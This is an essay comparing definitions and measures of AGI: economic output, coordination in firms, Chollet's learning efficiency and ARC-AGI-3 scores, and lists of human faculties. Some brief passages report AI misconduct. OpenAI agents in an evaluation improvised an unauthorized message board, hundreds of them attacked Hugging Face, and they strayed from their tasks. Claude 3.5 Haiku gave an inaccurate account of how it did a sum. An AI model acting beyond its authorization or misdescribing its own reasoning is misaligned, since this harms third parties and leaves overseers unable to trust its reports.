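A trial from November 2026 was closer to Suleyman's test. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a user told Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The model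 did a lot of work from one instruction, but its score on a measure of money earned would be zero until somebody subscribed.

### Forty-five times the code, twice the progress

Even within a single company, the result can vary greatly depending on which output is measured. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

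The figure of 45 compares amounts of code, which is an input to AI research, while METR's figure compares how fast the resulting models improve. Anthropic could have written 45 times as much code without its models improving any faster, if the extra code went into tests, dashboards and experiments that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Useful code can also have a limited effect, because research includes other work. Suppose writing code used to take half the time needed for each advance, and running experiments and deciding what to try next took the other half. If coding becomes 45 times faster and nothing else changes, an advance takes 0.5/45 + 0.5, or about 0.51, of the time it used to, so progress is about 1.96 times as fast. The split is invented, but the example shows that both figures can be accurate.

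Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a November 2026 post by the economist Robin Hanson, says METR's estimate could also reflect a one-time jump, or developers improving the metrics more than the models. Hanson also uses a third measure of output, the total pay of software engineers. It has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive. But that expectation depends on demand. If software becomes cheaper and customers don't want much more of it, total pay can stay flat or fall while productivity rises sharply.

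### Competence, coordination and the firm

A capable agent may also change the economy little because it has to compete with organizations. Imas, Koh and Legg argue in their October 2026 essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the effect of AI depends on how well agents work together as well as on their individual skills. In a note about the essay, Imas called the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object". Legg still defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as he did with Hutter in 2007, but the three now apply the idea to firms.

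*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents the formal model behind the essay. It distinguishes competence (skill at tasks such as coding and writing) from coordination (the ability to work with others). Greater competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before extra workers start to get in one another's way.

Their example has six coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which a weak skill pulls down sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, although no individual's skills have changed. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence, and there is some evidence for it outside the model.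 Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026), a column about the essay, reports that Imas and colleagues tested 100 people in six subjects and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs.

The most productive size for a firm depends on its average coordination, c:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

The specialists have a coordination of 0.75, so the best team size is six. Two other workers, called coordinators, score only 1 on both tasks but 0.97 for coordination. Adding one of them to a team raises the best size to seven. If coordination were 0.95, the best size would be 34, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Once coordination reaches 1, there is no best size, because each extra worker helps colleagues at least as much as they distract them. Above 1, output per worker grows without limit as the firm expands.

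Imas and colleagues use these two abilities to define four kinds of AI. In the example, firms sell to a large market that will buy any amount at a given price and to a niche market where demand is soon met.

| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best human on every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | All 14 people keep their jobs, but wages fall |
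| Supercompetent AI | Above every human on every task | No higher than 1 | AI firms still have about seven copies, and coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human on every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every human on every task | Above every human and above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and specialists find work only in the niche |

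Minimal AGI is an example of a capable agent that changes little. It matches the average person working alone, but people rarely work alone, and copies of one AI can't make up for one another's weaknesses. In the economic model, a firm of seven copies makes about 5 units of output per copy, while a human team of three coders, three writers and a coordinator makes 13 per person. The AI firms still affect everyone's pay, because anyone can run more copies at a fixed cost, and the extra output lowers the price. A specialist's wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90, but employment stays the same, so measuring AI's production by the human work it replaced would give a result of zero.

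Early evidence is fairly consistent with this. Infobae cites studies in which employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent and starting pay fell by 4.2 per cent, while experienced workers kept their jobs and pay. In a November 2026 survey of 58 companies that use Anthropic's models, only two had cut a job because of AI, though two-thirds had slowed hiring. These are correlations, and other causes may explain part of them.

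Current agents seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks and adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on an open mathematical problem, according to Infobae, and its researcher Noam Brown said he would give the number of agents less than 10 per cent of the credit. One exception came in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation improvised an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face together. They also got in one another's way and strayed from their assigned tasks, but agents that can organize an attack on that scale may soon be able to organize other work.

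The model is a limited guide to the real economy. Imas and colleagues call the formula in their example "a little 'ad hoc'" and stress that the four outcomes are not forecasts. Nobody has measured where a real AI system falls on their scale of coordination. The model represents coordination only by its effect on how a firm's output grows with its size, so it is hard to know whether an AI is near the threshold until someone can test for coordination separately. Jobs could also disappear before AI reaches the threshold. In a variant where people refuse to work for less than the cost of running one AI copy, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI coordination passes about 0.85.

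A more serious problem for measuring a single agent is that its earnings depend heavily on its colleagues. A coordinator earns 2.41 in a firm but would earn only 0.70 working alone. The coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 when the writers arrive, although their coding has not improved. Competition in the model also drives firms' profits to zero, so even a firm of superintelligent agents would never reach a profit threshold like the one in the Microsoft agreement.

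### When automation lowers the value of a task

Definitions like OpenAI's also have the problem that automating a task makes it cheaper. Suppose the businesses in a town spend £600,000 a year on bookkeeping, £300,000 on advertising and £100,000 on window displays. An AI learns to do the bookkeeping, so it can do 60 per cent of this work by value. Competition between copies then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 95 per cent, to £30,000. The town's total spending falls to £430,000, and the work the AI can do accounts for only 7 per cent of it. If the AI also learns advertising, and that price falls by the same proportion, its share will be 31 per cent, and window displays will account for the rest. An AI could therefore satisfy OpenAI's definition one year and fail it the next without getting worse at anything.

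People also move to other work as prices change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. Some of the work that keeps its value may be inherently impossible to automate. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas expects value to move to goods and services that people want partly because a human was involved. A robot could dance a ballet perfectly and still not provide the human performance that the audience is paying for. It would be strange to count the audience's preference against the robot's intelligence.

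Restrepo (2025) avoids the problem by describing AGI as making it feasible to perform all economically valuable work with computers. If an AI can do all of this work, it doesn't matter which tasks are expensive this year. In his analysis, people may still do some work that isn't essential to growth, and wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce that work. So if people still do a job, that isn't evidence that AI can't do it. But this standard is very high, and it doesn't help compare two systems that both fall short of it.

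A more practical answer is to fix a basket of tasks and their weights on a particular date, as statisticians do when they measure inflation by the cost of a fixed list of goods. With the town's original spending as the weights, the AI scores 60 per cent once it can do the bookkeeping and 90 per cent once it can do the advertising, whatever happens to prices afterwards. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index roughly follow this method, though they count every task or project equally. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few, a pattern that could have been hidden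 if the basket had changed with prices.

The fixed basket answers the objection if the goal is to measure what an agent can do, because the ability to keep accounts is the same whether bookkeeping is expensive or cheap. It doesn't answer the objection if the goal is to measure how much AI contributes to the economy today, because current prices are the right weights for that. A basket also goes out of date. One from 2018 would omit the supervision of AI agents, which is now a growing part of many jobs. Developers can also train their models on any list of tasks that stays the same for long enough. Under an old basket, even machines that nobody would call intelligent can score highly. In 1800 most people in most countries worked on farms, so by that year's weights, machines that could only plough, sow and harvest would do a large share of all economically valuable work.

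## Learning efficiency and human mental faculties as rival criteria

Machines could have done much of the farm work of 1800 without being able to learn anything else. Some researchers conclude that success at tasks is the wrong measure of intelligence, however many tasks a test includes. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors hold that general intelligence is the range of mental abilities that educated people have, so a system that lacks one of them falls short even if it earns a lot of money.

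### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, without making an intelligent machine, by building in the necessary knowledge or training the system on unlimited data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, gives an extreme example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the newest test in its ARC-AGI series. The paper describes a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying moves that people made. Because the program only replays those moves, it would fail if someone moved a wall.

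Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where the skills are valuable and the tasks involve some uncertainty. Priors are whatever the learner knows before it starts. His formal version separates the learner from the "skill programs" it produces. For example, a method for training neural networks to play games is a learner and can be more or less intelligent, while the finished network, which plays one game and no longer changes, has skill but no intelligence.

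### Two agents learn a new game

For a single task, Chollet's measure is roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over a chosen set of tasks, weights each task by how much the evaluator values it, and gives less credit to a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time. Generalization difficulty, priors and experience all rest on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. If the shortest program that plays a new game well enough is 1,000 bits long, an agent's priors are the share of those bits it has at the start. Its experience is the relevant information it receives from the game along the way, also divided by 1,000. Chollet excludes information the agent has already absorbed, but counts information it was shown before and failed to absorb.

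Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that the agent must supply itself. It is high when the simplest behaviour that worked during training would not work later. Chollet's example uses labelled points on a line. During training, the learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

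Suppose two agents reach the same score in the new game, one after 20 actions and the other after 20,000. Both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits. The fast agent gets 500 more from its 20 actions and works out the remaining 300. The slow agent has to see the same things repeatedly, so it is shown 40,000 bits before it has learned enough. The table, which uses invented figures, adds a third agent whose developers knew the game and built in almost the whole solution.

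| Agent | Actions needed | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result for equal skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Slow learner | 20,000 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| Prepared agent | 20 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The fast learner scores almost 60 times as high as the slow one. It also scores about 20 times as high as the prepared agent, although someone watching the two play would see no difference. The formula doesn't include the number of actions, so if the slow agent had spent 19,000 of its actions in an empty corridor with nothing to discover, those actions would not have lowered its score.

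Under Chollet's definition, a system that began with the ability to run any business, cure any disease and win any game would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to learn. This is hard to accept for anyone who starts from McCarthy's definition, but Chollet embraces it, writing that high skill and high intelligence are "different concepts altogether". He also says that his definition is not the only valid one and that he chose it to give research a useful direction. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, takes the sensible middle position that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but the everyday notion probably doesn't reduce to it.

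### Does a measure of success already reward fast learning?

Legg and Hutter respond to definitions of this sort by arguing that slow learning already reduces an agent's reward. That is true, but the share lost depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose one agent needs 20,000 actions to learn a game and another needs 20, and each earns nothing until it has learned and a steady reward afterwards. Over a million actions, the slow learner loses 2 per cent of the possible total and the fast one loses 0.002 per cent, so their scores are nearly the same. Over 40,000 actions, the slow learner loses half and the fast one loses 0.05 per cent.

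The reply also leaves out priors. The prepared agent earns as much reward as the fast learner, so Legg and Hutter's measure gives them the same score in this game. A defender could answer that the measure covers every computable environment and that nobody can build in the solutions to all of them. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the measure gives much of its weight to a few simple environments.

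Whether the omission is a fault depends on the measure's purpose. A shop owner has no reason to care whether the agent learned to set prices last month or already knew how when it was installed. The owner would start to care if the street closed for repairs and the shop had to become a delivery business, a change nobody had prepared the agent for. Chollet's criterion targets such cases. Legg and Hutter's also covers them, but combines them with many cases where preparation is enough.

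Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet leaves the amount of computation out of his measure. He lists computing, time, energy and risk as things a learner might also use efficiently, but he considers efficient use of information the most useful target for research.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks to include. He rejects their single scale for all possible agents and argues that a test of general intelligence has to use human tasks as its frame of reference. He compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim across lakes, but they would not last on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of cities on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest city next. Chollet concludes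 that human intelligence is broad but specialized, and that valuing one set of tasks over another is subjective. Legg and Hutter also favor some tasks over others when they pick a reference machine. Chollet makes this choice openly, but his approach is of little use for assessing an agent whose tasks have nothing in common with ours.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

Chollet's formula is uncomputable for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's, so he designed a test to go with it. Each puzzle in the original ARC-AGI of 2019 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, which was meant to make memorizing useless, and this worked for about five years. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how models may then have got around this safeguard by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles.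 When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the digits in a puzzle by the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data. If so, developers had produced the skill by giving the model extensive experience of such puzzles, intentionally or not.

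ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist when out of sight and that some things move in pursuit of a goal. To prevent lucky wins, the designers aimed for levels that a player pressing keys at random would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries.

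The score for a level compares the number of actions the agent took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions, an agent that also needs 20 scores 100 per cent, one that needs 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 4 per cent. The testers stop an agent at five times the baseline, so the slow learner that needs 20,000 actions scores nothing. Agents earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more than early ones, but the score for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

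This is simpler than Chollet's formula. It counts actions instead of information, and it doesn't measure priors. The games are meant to keep priors low by being unlike one another and unlike existing video games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game count towards the total, not thinking. An agent could simulate a million possible futures before each move without penalty.

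The foundation had about ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let a lucky choice early in a level set the standard. LessWrong user momom2 objects that people who failed still don't affect the baseline, so an average person wouldn't score 100 per cent.

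The foundation's data support that objection. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried another did. The private games are harder. These results are consistent with the foundation's claim that people can solve every game, which requires only that somebody solved each one, but they are hard to reconcile with Alberto's statement in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 newsletter, that humans reliably score above 90 per cent.

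### GPT-6 Astra reaches the human baseline

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent, and about three months after that, in July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent in one that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features. The newest results are from 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with OpenAI's features, and that the company Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition for open-source systems with 72.56 per cent.

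The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, Astra chooses which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. The other also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit the context window. OpenAI had already found that these features mattered. With them enabled in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

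Astra's lower score therefore seems to come more from losing track of what it had learned than from learning slowly. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used about half as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in the harness with OpenAI's features. It also scored at least 96.7 per cent there at every setting for reasoning length, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as the one the benchmark supports. But people who took the test kept their memories from one move to the next, so the higher figure may be the fairer comparison with them, however much of it is due to the harness.

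With OpenAI's features and the longest reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it eventually won. Astra's notes give some idea of how it played so efficiently. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record how the parts moved and what to do next.

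Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at about 27 times the price. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the people in the study received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Neither Chollet's formula nor the ARC-AGI-3 score takes this cost into account.

### What the result means for Chollet's criterion

The foundation's standard for beating ARC-AGI-3 was to match human action efficiency on private games that the system had never seen. Astra did that on the half of the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. It is less clear that Astra would score well on Chollet's original formula, because that formula divides by priors as well as experience. In 2019 he wrote that nobody should use a test of this kind on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Astra has learned from far more text than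 anyone could read. That training counts as priors if the learner is the trained model, or as experience if the learner is the training method. The formula would divide by it in either case, but the ARC-AGI-3 score does not include it.

The best defence of the test is that Chollet counts only knowledge that is relevant to the task. Knowing the history of Rome doesn't help anyone work out which coloured block is the door. If the games are as new as their designers intended, little of what Astra knows is relevant beyond the core knowledge it shares with people. Practice on thousands of similar games would be relevant, though, and outsiders can't easily rule out that Astra had it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, found the result impressive but complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that we don't know much about how the system works.

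The foundation's analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop also wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Chollet also publicly gave the score in the standard harness as 66 per cent, while the published figure was 62.7.

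The foundation is cautious because it defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 covers only small games with fixed goals and no element of chance, and the foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. There is also evidence that the efficiency doesn't carry over to everything. For example, Astra only partly succeeded at the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff.

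The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is harder to derive from Chollet's definition. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that it will test invention, which Knoop sees as the main remaining gap. Invention here means coming up with new concepts and research programmes instead of pursuing goals that already exist. It is reasonable to require this of a general intelligence, but someone can learn very quickly and never invent anything. If systems match people at learning and still lack something important, learning efficiency was only part of what the foundation meant by intelligence.

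### General intelligence as ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from humans, the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. They define AGI as an AI that thinks with at least the versatility and skill of "a well-educated adult". To make this precise, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups. The theory draws on more than a century of research into how scores on different mental tests correlate, and most major IQ tests now follow it to some extent.

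Their version has ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of an overall AGI score:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
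| Working memory | Add a number to a short list and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Do simple arithmetic quickly | 3% | 3% |
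| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so an evaluator can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the evaluation, but two evaluators may give the same system different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep their definition separate from economic value, noting that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They also give Chollet's criterion a much smaller role than he does. Puzzles like those in ARC-AGI fall under on-the-spot reasoning, so a perfect score on them could add at most 10 points to the total. It would probably add fewer, because on-the-spot reasoning also includes deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe.

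### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published a similar list in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Shane Legg is a co-author. In 2007 he and Hutter argued that a broad enough measure of success would capture such faculties indirectly, whereas the new framework tests each one directly.

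The framework gives each system a profile instead of an overall score. Evaluators would test the system on many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that an independent party has checked. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The profile would record the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the 50th percentile on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one below it on any faculty would probably struggle in some. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

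This avoids a weakness in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which compares systems with an educated adult but awards points without testing a sample of adults on the same tasks. However, Hendrycks and colleagues have scored real systems, whereas the profiles in DeepMind's paper are hypothetical. Good tests were still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so DeepMind launched a public contest to build them, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

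### Gaps that a total hides

Suppose two agents run similar shops and earn the same profit. One forgets everything overnight, so its owner spends half an hour each morning telling it what happened the day before. The other has an excellent memory but believes whatever suppliers tell it, and its suppliers have so far been honest. Profit doesn't show that the first shop will fail if the owner goes on holiday, or that the second will fail when a dishonest supplier turns up. Testing each faculty would reveal both weaknesses in advance and show the developers what to fix.

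Hendrycks and colleagues call a remedy like the owner's a capability contortion, in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Developers often give a model a huge amount of text at the start of each session because it can't store what it learned in the last one. This works for a while, but it needs a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails on tasks that last days or weeks. Similarly, looking up facts online may hide how often a model would misremember them. Burnell and colleagues are more willing to count such aids. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools, though they note that a memory test is a poor measure of memory if the system can search the web.

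A sum of ten abilities can also hide gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system gets nine points for being 90 per cent proficient at speed, even if it can't retain anything new, and doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already compared the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warned that a system could total 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. Taking the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum would fit that comparison, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide the large improvement between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total, which seems right.

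A full set of faculties still doesn't guarantee that a system will achieve anything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the psychometric approach for its century of test-building and its clear comparison group. But it notes that the definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough. An AI could score 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' list and do nothing until prompted.

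### Do the lists measure intelligence or likeness to people?

Psychologists derived their groups of abilities from how people differ from one another. A different kind of mind might have differently grouped abilities, or manage without some of the human ones. McCarthy made the same point about IQ tests with his example of repeating digits. Hendrycks and colleagues' list includes a task of this kind under working memory, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for that part. The list also includes points for reaction time and for moving a mouse pointer quickly.

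The objection applies even to people. A deaf professor could score at most 88 per cent, losing 10 points for auditory processing and 2 for auditory working memory. Few people would conclude from this that the professor lacks general intelligence. Similarly, an AI that could not hear but could read transcripts might run a company well, yet it would still fall short of AGI by the list's standard.

Part of the reply is that the lists cover what a system can do and leave open how it does it. Burnell and colleagues count any system that keeps track of information over time as having memory, whether or not it works like a brain. They include reading digital text directly, which people can't do, and expect to add other non-human abilities later. They also accept that some aspects of human thinking may not matter for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues can add that they set out to define human-level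 AI, so they intend the comparison with humans. Chollet disagrees with them about much else, but he also thinks human tasks are the only practical frame of reference.

This answers the objection that the lists require a human mechanism, but it doesn't justify each item on them. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. That is plausible for planning, since an agent that can't plan will probably struggle with a job with many steps. It is less obvious for some other faculties, and Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still need to measure how much each one matters for practical work.

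## Does effective action require a particular kind of thinking?

A mental faculty matters to an agent's effectiveness only if the agent would do worse without it. Asking what kind of thinking effective action requires can mean asking whether an agent must think like a human, whether it must have a particular internal structure, such as a model of its surroundings, or whether it must be able to judge its own goals. An agent could need any one of these without needing the others.

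### Thinking like a human

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), an early scheme for grading progress toward general intelligence, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind held that a system doesn't need to think like a human to qualify. Their first principle was to judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. They graded systems on how well they perform compared with skilled adults, and on how wide a range of tasks. A system could therefore reach the top level without being conscious or understanding things as people do. They treated the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, but a system can show that ability by what it does.

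Chess is the best-known case of a machine succeeding by a different method from people's. A grandmaster considers a handful of promising moves and relies on experience to dismiss the rest. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. It made up for searching less by judging each position better, which is closer to what people do.

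So very different mixtures of search and judgement can produce excellent chess. But chess has exact rules, which a program can use to work out precisely what each move leads to, and nobody can give the shop agent rules like that for its street.

Natural selection involves no thinking. Organisms vary by chance, and variants that reproduce better become more common, so useful features accumulate without planning. This lack of foresight can produce roundabout anatomy. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. Giraffes inherited this layout from fish-like ancestors that had no necks, and selection could only lengthen the nerve step by step.

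Natural selection produces well-adapted results without thought, though it is hardly an agent, since nothing in it takes in observations and chooses actions. It is very wasteful, as Yudkowsky complained. An agent that learned to run a shop this way might have to go bankrupt thousands of times before it found a decent pricing rule. An agent with only one shop needs some way to reject bad ideas before trying them.

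Researchers can look inside a language model to check how it reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. Some of its steps resembled a person's. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered Sacramento. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it chose a possible rhyme before starting the second line, then wrote the line to lead up to that word.

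To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to work out that it must end in 5, then combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do, rather than the method it had used. These are selected examples from a small and now old model, and the team's methods gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

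Language models also seem to be organized differently from human brains. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser notes that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language models don't separate language and reasoning this cleanly.

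Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body. Some researchers insist that it does, even though they accept that its thinking may be unlike ours. Ma and Narayanan count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They argue that most of these require the agent's symbols to be tied to something outside them that behaves consistently, but that this can be the internet rather than a physical environment. Their example is a software agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online, with help from a person who follows its instructions, for instance to pass checks that keep bots out. The example is slightly less clear-cut than they suggest, because the agent relies on that person's body for some tasks. However, the agent does all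 the planning itself, and human managers also rely on other people for physical work.

### Block's lookup table

Even if an agent needn't think like a human, how it processes information may still matter. McCarthy made this point long before he wrote his definition. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) quotes a 1956 passage in which McCarthy and Claude Shannon imagine a machine with a stored response to every possible input. They wrote that it would pass Turing's test but would not fit our usual idea of thinking.

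Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, developed this into a full argument against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a large and clever team writing down every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second line. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

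The machine has the capacity in question, because it would reply sensibly whatever the judge said. Yet Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it showed was its programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The table would be very large. Suppose the judge chooses from only 1,000 possible messages on each of 20 turns. The machine needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second, and 1,000^20, or 10^60, for the last. The machine's own lines don't increase this number because the judge's messages determine them. If each entry took one atom, the table would need as many atoms as several billion Earths contain. Block estimated that an hour of unrestricted conversation would require about 10^1500 strings.

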